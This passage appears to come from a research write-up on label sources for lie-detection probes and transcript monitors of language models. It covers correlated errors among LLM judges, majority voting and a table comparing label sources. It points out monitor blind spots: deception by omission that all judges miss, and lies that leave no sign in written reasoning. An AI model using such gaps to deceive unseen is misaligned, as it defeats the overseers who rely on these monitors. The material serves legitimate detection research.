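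Now suppose that 60 of the transcripts mislead by omission and all three judges miss them, while each judge's other 40 misses fall independently among the remaining 940 transcripts. The majority vote misses all 60 omissions but only about 5 other transcripts. Omissions account for 92% of its wrong labels, compared with 60% for a single judge. The majority labels contain fewer errors, but most of those that remain follow a pattern that a probe can learn. If only one judge missed the omissions, the other two would outvote it.

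Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. For three frontier judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, as in one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the formula gives only 1.4.

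In Kohli's main test, the nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. Keeping only unanimous labels would still leave errors, since 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts, which covered 319 of the 1,000 items, were wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

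Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find the judges' shared mistakes and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. This is more useful than adding another similar judge. Without trusted labels, the errors that remain after a vote are those that most language models make, so a transcript monitor is likely to make them too.

### How the label sources compare

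The table applies when the monitor is a language model about as capable as the judges and has no evidence beyond the transcript.

| Source of labels | What fixes the label | What can go wrong | Would the monitor share the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | The judge's reading of the transcript | The judge misreads certain kinds of transcript | Often, especially if it is the same model |
| Majority of several judges | The verdict of most judges | Errors common to most judges remain | Very likely |
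| Instruction to lie | The prompt given to the model | The probe learns to detect the instruction or obedience | Usually not |
| Fact stated in the conversation | A contradiction between the fact and the reply | The examples may not resemble lies about hidden knowledge | Rarely for label errors, but it may also miss hidden lies |
| Belief shown without pressure | The model's answer in a neutral setting | A changed answer may reflect uncertainty or a bad question | Usually not |
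| Belief shown in written reasoning | A sign of the belief in the reasoning | Lies without such a sign drop out of the data | Yes, it would miss the same lies |
| A few trusted examples | Careful human review or a confirmed incident | Important kinds of deception are missing | Yes, if a similar monitor found the examples |
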